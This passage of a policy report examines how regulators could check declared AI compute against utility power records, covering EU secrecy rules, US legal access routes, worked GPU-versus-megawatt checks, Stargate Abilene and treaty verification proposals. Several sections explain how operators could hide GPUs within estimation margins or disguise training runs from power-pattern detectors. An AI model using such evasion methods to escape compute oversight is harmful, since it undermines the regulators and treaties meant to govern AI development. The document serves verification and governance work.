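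Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. They pointed in particular to the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. An EU official replied that the Commission had, as usual, analyzed the feedback and adopted a text reflecting it. Sources close to the matter said the Commission feared that operators would stop reporting if the public could see each site's data.

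That fear is reasonable, but reporting has also been poor under secrecy. Only 36% of eligible data centers, about 770, have reported, and the Commission considers 80% of the data accurate and reliable. Publication might have made reporting worse, or it might have let neighbors and researchers point out missing sites and implausible numbers. In May 2026, members of the European Parliament demanded that the Commission drop the clause, according to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*.

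The clause is also hard to reconcile with the Energy Efficiency Directive. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), a draft from March, acknowledges that the directive has member states require data centers to publish certain information themselves. That information includes installed power, with an exception for business secrets. A registry might therefore find on an operator's website the same figure that the Commission has to withhold.

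The EU is starting to make a little of the reported data public. In September 2026 the Commission published a regulation that creates a public sustainability label for each site. Parliament and the Council then had two months to scrutinize it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Under the July draft, the first labels are expected by August 15, 2027, and would grade PUE and water use from A to G, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026).

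Class A means a PUE of 1.15 or less. If a class A site draws 100 MW on average, its IT equipment draws at least 87 MW. But Linklaters lists no megawatt figure among the label's contents, so the label would narrow an estimate of the overhead without revealing the site's size. The first review of the scheme, due by the end of 2028, could add audits of the reported data, which would make the confidential figures more useful to any regulator allowed to see them.

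### What secrecy protects

Grid officials have good reason to worry about sabotage. In 2013, attackers with rifles damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. A diagram of a cluster's essential equipment would help someone plan a similar attack. Operators also worry that rival companies or foreign governments could use contract prices and construction schedules to learn when a developer will have more compute. Proprietary data was also an issue in the lawsuit that ended EIA's 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners, according to Utility Dive.

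These arguments are much weaker for last year's peak demand. Epoch AI already publishes estimates for the largest sites, and anyone can see their buildings and substations from above. A saboteur gains little from learning that a campus drew 133 MW rather than 150 MW. ERCOT already treats some information as less sensitive with age. Under its rules, many schedules and instructions for power plants lose their protection after 60 or 180 days.

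Ratepayer groups care about individual sites because other customers may have to pay for power lines that a utility built for one campus. They need to know whether the campus used the capacity it reserved. Journalists and researchers need site data to test companies' claims. Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies AI's environmental footprint at VU Amsterdam, told Schmidt and Joyner that public information is "extremely limited". Most of these needs concern megawatts, water and money, so utilities could meet them without publishing wiring diagrams or lists of chips.

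### Legal routes for a national registry

The United States has no national compute registry, but the table assumes that Congress has created one that can issue subpoenas. In the table, "new law" means a further law written to open that particular record.

| Record | Consent | Agreement between agencies | Subpoena | New law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter readings and contracts | Yes, from the customer | Yes, where a state commission has the record and may share it | Yes | Yes |
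| ERCOT's protected files | Yes, from the company that supplied them | Not without a change to ERCOT's rules | Yes, after notice and a request for a protective order | Yes |
| Similar-request disclosures in Texas | Yes, from the developer's own copy | Not with the utility | Probably, because federal law generally overrides state law | Yes |
| Critical infrastructure information | Sometimes | Yes, with FERC | Yes, with limits on access | Yes |
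| Answers to Form EIA-872 | Yes, from the operator | No | No | Yes, for future surveys |
| Trade secrets in agency files | Yes, from the owner | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Local files under an NDA | Yes, from the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Europe, a national registry could ask the operator for a copy of its report. It is unclear whether the secrecy clause allows an energy authority to share the report with an AI regulator in confidence, so an amendment to the EU regulation would be safer than an informal agreement.

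Asking for consent is quick but unreliable. Almost none of the projects in ERCOT's community survey had agreed to publication by early December. Operators might be more willing to share figures with one regulator than with the public, but if a registry had to ask each time, the companies it most needed to check would probably be the least likely to answer.

Subpoenas suit a dispute over a known site. They are less useful for finding unknown sites, because officials have to know which utility to ask and justify the request. Officials could find those sites more easily if a law required every utility to report its largest computing customers. The law should also state that the registry may use the figures to enforce AI rules. Otherwise, an operator facing a fine could argue that it had supplied them only to help keep the grid stable.

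### Middle courses

A registry often needs only a yes or no from the utility. Suppose an operator's declaration implies that its highest metered demand last year was about 133 MW. The registry could ask whether the reading was between 120 and 150 MW. A yes would support the declaration without revealing the site's hourly demand, its electricity price or its plans to expand.

Repeated questions would defeat the purpose because each well-chosen question halves the range. Ten of them could narrow a figure between 0 and 1,024 MW to within 1 MW. The law could limit the registry to one question per site each year, with the width of the range fixed in advance.

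Even a yes-or-no answer needs legal permission. ERCOT's rules cover information that reveals protected data, and an answer about a named customer arguably does so. EIA couldn't answer from its survey forms at all, because the registry would use the answer for regulation. A range reveals less about operators, so they have less reason to refuse consent or oppose a law.

Alternatively, utilities could publish each large site's peak demand a year late. The largest sites are growing so fast that a competitor would learn little about a rival from a year-old figure. Researchers could still use it to check what the company had announced at the time.

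Researchers could also work with confidential records under supervision. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments*, from February 2026, covers the security requirements for access to its confidential data. According to PRIA's *EIA Invites Input on Securing Sensitive Energy Data*, researchers would work at EIA's headquarters after signing an access agreement and an NDA, completing training and affirming that they are US citizens. EIA expects about 20 applicants a year. If the new survey asks for both IT power and facility power, these researchers could publish the typical ratio of the two for large sites, which would improve outside estimates of compute. But they couldn't tell an AI regulator which sites had given EIA a figure that differed from the one in their declarations.

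## How would a regulator cross-check a declaration?

Suppose a registry has legal access to the utility's readings for one site, and to any permits and contracts. Each kind of record limits the operator's figures differently:

| Record | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Metered demand plus on-site generation in the same hour | How much computing ran in that hour | Chips that were idle or switched off |
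| Capacity of the grid connection plus the on-site plant | How much computing could run at once | How much of that capacity the operator uses |
| Contracted capacity | How much the site may draw from the grid | On-site generation |
| Backup generators | The smallest likely size of a finished site | The largest |
| Interconnection requests and permits | Nothing, since they record intentions | What the developer built |

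The first row is the best evidence. If a site drew 150 MW in one hour, it has equipment that uses 150 MW, and its chips can't have done more computing in that hour than 150 MW supports.

Neither power demand nor power supply limits how many chips a company owns. A GPU in a warehouse draws no power. If idle AI servers draw 20% of their rated power, as the Berkeley Lab model assumes, 10,000 idle GB200s add only about 4 MW to a site's IT power. An operator can also install more GPUs than its supply could run at full power by lowering their power limit, as Meta did.

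An official could go through the records in six steps:

1. Match the site across the records. The address and the meter's identification number are safer than names, since a company like xAI may hold its permits through a subsidiary. A campus can also have several meters.
2. Put the figures on one basis, such as the load of the whole facility in a single hour, including any power generated on site.
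3. Convert the declared chips into megawatts and the measured megawatts into chips, with a range for every uncertain factor.
4. Compare the ranges. If they overlap, the records are consistent with the declaration, though they don't prove it.
5. If the ranges don't overlap, ask the operator for an explanation and for documents that someone else can confirm.
6. If the explanation doesn't hold up, inspect the site.

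### A declaration of 40,000 GPUs

Suppose an operator declares 40,000 GB200-generation GPUs. At the usual 2,088 W each, they need about 84 MW of IT power. The utility's highest reading is 150 MW, and the site has no power plant of its own. If the regulator assumes a peak PUE of 1.3, about 115 MW is left for IT equipment, enough for about 55,000 of these GPUs. The regulator can't yet account for about 32 MW, which could power about 15,000 more GPUs.

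The gap could come from the conversion, so the official should test that first. "GB200-generation" might include the GB300, whose higher power rating would raise the requirement to 92 MW. If the operator limits its GPUs to 960 W each, the requirement falls to 74 MW. A peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.5 would leave 100 to 125 MW for IT equipment. That is above the whole 74–92 MW range, so the official has good grounds to ask for an explanation.

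| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Some halls contain ordinary servers or storage | Power readings for each hall, purchase records |
| Another company has a cluster on the same meter | The lease, and that company's own declaration |
| The operator added GPUs after filing | Delivery dates, and monthly peaks that rise after the filing date |
| Cooling and losses are larger than assumed | IT and facility readings from the same hour, showing a ratio of about 1.8 |
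| Builders were testing new halls with electric heaters | Test reports, and a peak that lasted only days |
| Batteries were recharging | Battery logs, and a peak that followed an outage |
| Cryptocurrency machines remain on the site | Demand that drops when electricity is expensive |
| The operator has GPUs it didn't declare | A count of the racks, the chipmaker's sales records |

The utility's past readings can rule out several of these explanations. If the site has drawn about 150 MW steadily since before the operator filed, then heaters, batteries and later deliveries can't be the reason. A peak PUE of 1.8 would be far above the values reported for large AI sites. That leaves ordinary servers, mining machines, another company's cluster or undeclared GPUs, and the regulator may not be able to tell which from the utility's meter alone.

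An inspector can settle the matter by counting racks. At 72 GPUs per rack, 40,000 GPUs fill 556 racks and 55,000 fill 764. A difference of more than 200 racks should be obvious to someone walking through the halls, provided they see every hall.

The amount of undeclared compute that the 32 MW gap could power depends on the chip model. It could run about 22,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 39,000 H100s. If the undeclared chips were Rubins, they would provide 71,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 101,000 from the 40,000 declared GPUs. At the top of that range, the operator would have declared less than half of its compute.

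*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a verifier with ambiguous findings like these could first request clarification, then investigate the site or organization more closely, then use more intrusive methods than the rules normally allow. In extreme cases, it could demand that the operator turn off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. A pause would be out of proportion to an unexplained 32 MW that might turn out to be email servers, but a deadline for answering the request for clarification is sensible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give governments five days to respond, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

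If the meter's peak is lower than the declaration implies, the evidence is much weaker. A peak of 80 MW would leave about 62 MW of IT power, enough for only 29,500 GPUs. The operator might have exaggerated, but it might also run gas turbines, have some halls waiting for network equipment, or never have used all its GPUs at once. An official who suspects exaggeration needs a chip count or delivery records, because GPUs that have never run don't add to the meter reading.

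### What an operator could hide within the margins

An operator can also understate its cluster and still pass the check. If the official accepts any peak PUE up to 1.5 and any GPU up to the GB300's power rating, a declaration of 40,000 GPUs is consistent with a facility peak of up to 137 MW. A site with a peak PUE of 1.2 and GPUs limited to 960 W could run about 62,000 GPUs on 137 MW, or 55% more than it declared.

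The margins shrink if operators must also declare their peak PUE and power limit. If this operator declared its true values of 1.2 and 960 W, 40,000 GPUs would account for at most about 89 MW, and a 137 MW peak would be well above that. To hide GPUs, an operator could declare a PUE of 1.5, but it would have to support that figure with cooling designs and readings from inside the building.

A matching megawatt figure also doesn't confirm the chip model. An operator that declared GB200s but installed Rubins would have roughly two to three times the declared compute at the same meter reading.

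### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

A regulator could use several records to narrow these margins, but only if the records don't share the same errors. Stargate Abilene is a good test because Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power for one building there, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, before it settled on 147 MW.

The highest estimate is 37% above the lowest, which is good agreement for work done mostly from outside. But several of the Abilene figures come from the same company, the developer Crusoe. It reported 103 MW of IT power per building and, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, also disclosed that each building has 50,000 Blackwell GPUs. The usual conversion gives 104 MW for 50,000 GB200s. This match shows that Crusoe's two figures are consistent with each other, not that the building contains 50,000 GPUs.

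Oracle, which owns the chips, has also given a power figure, but it may not be independent. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* quotes an Oracle executive as saying in September 2026 that six of the eight buildings, "representing 618 megawatts", had been delivered to the customer. That is exactly 103 MW per building. Oracle may have measured the power itself, but it could easily have taken the number from its agreement with Crusoe.

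The equipment outside is better evidence because a company can't change it by issuing a statement. Abilene has a 200 MW substation and a 1 GW substation, which together come to 150 MW per building. A regulator can also estimate power from the cooling units without relying on Crusoe's statements. However, if Abilene was among the sites that Epoch AI used to tune its cooling model, that estimate isn't fully independent of the others. Both kinds of equipment also follow Crusoe's design, so they show the load it planned for, and the halls could still be half empty.

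The number of sources can therefore overstate the strength of the evidence. If *n* estimates are equally uncertain and each pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth only

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent estimates. With six sources and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.7. Nobody has measured the correlation for Abilene, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but it shows why one meter reading could be worth more than another three documents from the developer.

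The sources also differed on timing. By March 24, 2026, satellite images showed four buildings that looked complete, with a combined 412 MW of IT power. On April 22, Oracle said that 200 MW was operational, about what two buildings would provide. An official who counted all four buildings that month would have overestimated the cluster's operating capacity by about a factor of two.

Epoch AI's current total for the site is 824 MW, but the last 206 MW is based on an estimated construction schedule. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, so Epoch AI assumed they would take as long to finish as an earlier one had. Monthly readings from the utility and the on-site gas plant would show whether this assumption was right.

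Cross-checks can also expose a problem in a careful analysis. Epoch AI describes the 200 MW substation as enough for the first two buildings, but at 147 MW each, they would need 294 MW at full load. The five gas turbines in place when the first building opened could have covered the difference. If they didn't, the buildings drew less than their full load or one of the figures is wrong. An official who found this gap in a declaration should ask for the turbines' output in the busiest hour.

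### Power in proposals for international verification

Researchers have mostly discussed these checks as a way for countries to monitor one another under a treaty on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for such agreements and found that five include power monitoring to find hidden data centers, and six include satellite surveillance.

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that large-scale AI needs a lot of physical equipment, which is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Under the superintelligence treaty draft, inspectors would visit any site with unusually high power use. They might visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody had secretly converted one into a data center. According to the draft, countries can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence because it is less sensitive.

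Power data would do little to help enforce the draft's limit, however. The draft would require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility, but 16 H100s need only about 23 kilowatts. To find clusters that small, the draft relies on other methods, including mandatory reports, chip sales records, informants and inspections.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that governments should focus on tracking chips, not data centers. Their main concern is distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one model. A country could divide 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000, each drawing about 6 MW, the same power as 5,500 American homes. They consider this power draw too small to help find secret sites, and point out that one US naval reactor can supply tens of megawatts or more.

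More efficient chips have strengthened Scher and Thiergart's argument. With Nvidia's Rubin chips, the compute of 5,000 H100s needs only about 1.4 to 2.3 MW of IT power. Nobody has shown that a country could train a frontier model this way without a large loss of efficiency, but Scher and Thiergart judge that a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford even a 30% higher cost.

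Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also assume that distributed training will work well, so their proposals cover small data centers too. They think countries can use satellites and intelligence to learn, in broad terms, what others are investing in compute and power infrastructure. Verifying rules about what the chips may compute would require cooperation and special hardware in the data centers. They judge that this isn't possible today but would be after five years of serious effort.

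### Compute accounting

Baker and colleagues go further and ask whether power readings could show that an operator has accounted for all the work its chips did. They call this compute accounting. The verifier estimates the total compute used at a known data center, subtracts the work the operator has declared and shown to be genuine, and looks at what is left.

They warn that there is no simple way to get from a chip's power draw to its rate of computation. Depending on the task, the hardware and the software, a chip may do anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of the operations it is capable of. They describe three methods:

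- count the hours that chips were active, and assume that the declared work ran efficiently
- estimate the total number of operations from power and other measurements
- check that the pattern of power use matches the pattern expected from the declared work

For the first method, electricity meters on the equipment that feeds each server could show when its chips were active. The declared work then accounts for this many chip-hours:

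chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Suppose the 40,000 declared GB200s all run for 30 days, for a total of 28.8 million chip-hours. The operator declares one training run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> 8-bit operations. If the verifier assumes the chips ran at 50% of their peak speed, the run accounts for 22.2 million chip-hours, leaving 23% of the total unexplained. At 40%, the run accounts for 27.8 million, leaving less than 4% unexplained.

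Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume high utilization, so that an operator couldn't hide work by running its software more efficiently than expected. An honest operator with slow software can then look guilty of hiding work, so they suggest giving such operators technical help. They expect methods of this kind to be useful mainly where the rules can tolerate large errors.

A verifier would also have to check that the meters recorded all the power the site used. Baker and colleagues recommend looking for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and comparing the readings with the site's cooling equipment and heat output. The same advice applies to an ordinary registry, as the turbines in Memphis and Southaven show.

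Later work has concentrated on patterns in power use. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, says that external monitoring becomes much more effective once verifiers have had temporary access to sample workloads, because they can then learn which patterns of power draw and network activity come from harmless uses. Kimpson and colleagues found in simulations that an operator could often hide training from their detector in a five-minute reading only by greatly varying the work in each step. In small experiments, training with this variation needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

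### Is a power check enough as a first screen?

Small, dispersed sites are the most serious gap. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a utility would certainly notice a steady 10 MW load, but that the load could belong to a paper mill, a hospital campus or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that EIA has identified in the United States. An operator can also avoid the utility by generating its own power. Epoch AI's database, which concentrates on large sites, covers an estimated 46% (range 30% to 79%) of the world's operating AI compute. Much of the rest may be at sites that an official would struggle to identify by their power use alone.

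Power records also can't show who uses the chips. At Abilene, Crusoe developed the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, but the meter reading would be the same with any other tenant. Readings taken at short intervals may reveal the rhythm of training, but they can't show what a model is learning or whether it is safe.

Chip records fill some of these gaps. A sales record can give the exact model and number of chips, the two facts that a megawatt figure leaves most uncertain. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Scher and Thiergart add that fewer than 20 factories make these chips, so governments could track new chips from the factory onward.

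Sales records don't show where a chip is now or whether it is running, and they miss smuggled chips. The superintelligence treaty draft estimates that smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Power readings are therefore a useful check on chip records. If a company bought 40,000 GPUs and none of its known sites shows a matching rise in demand, the GPUs may be in storage or at a site missing from the registry.

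A regulator's need for chip counts and inspections depends on whom it is checking. Scher and Thiergart accept that a focus on data centers may be sufficient for domestic regulation, where nobody expects a government to be helping the operator cheat. A company that buys 100 MW from a utility has little chance of hiding the load, and the utility already measures it. For a national registry of large clusters, power records are a good first screen because they are cheap to collect, cover every month of the year, and show which sites need a visit. Between rival governments, they would be too weak even for that, because a state can control the utility, its meters and its own power plants.

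Even a domestic registry should inspect some sites that pass, since an operator could have 50% more GPUs than it declared, or a newer model, without failing the power check. Inspectors could count all 556 racks and open a random sample of 30. If a tenth of the racks held Rubins instead of the declared GB200s, the sample would include at least one of those racks about 96% of the time.
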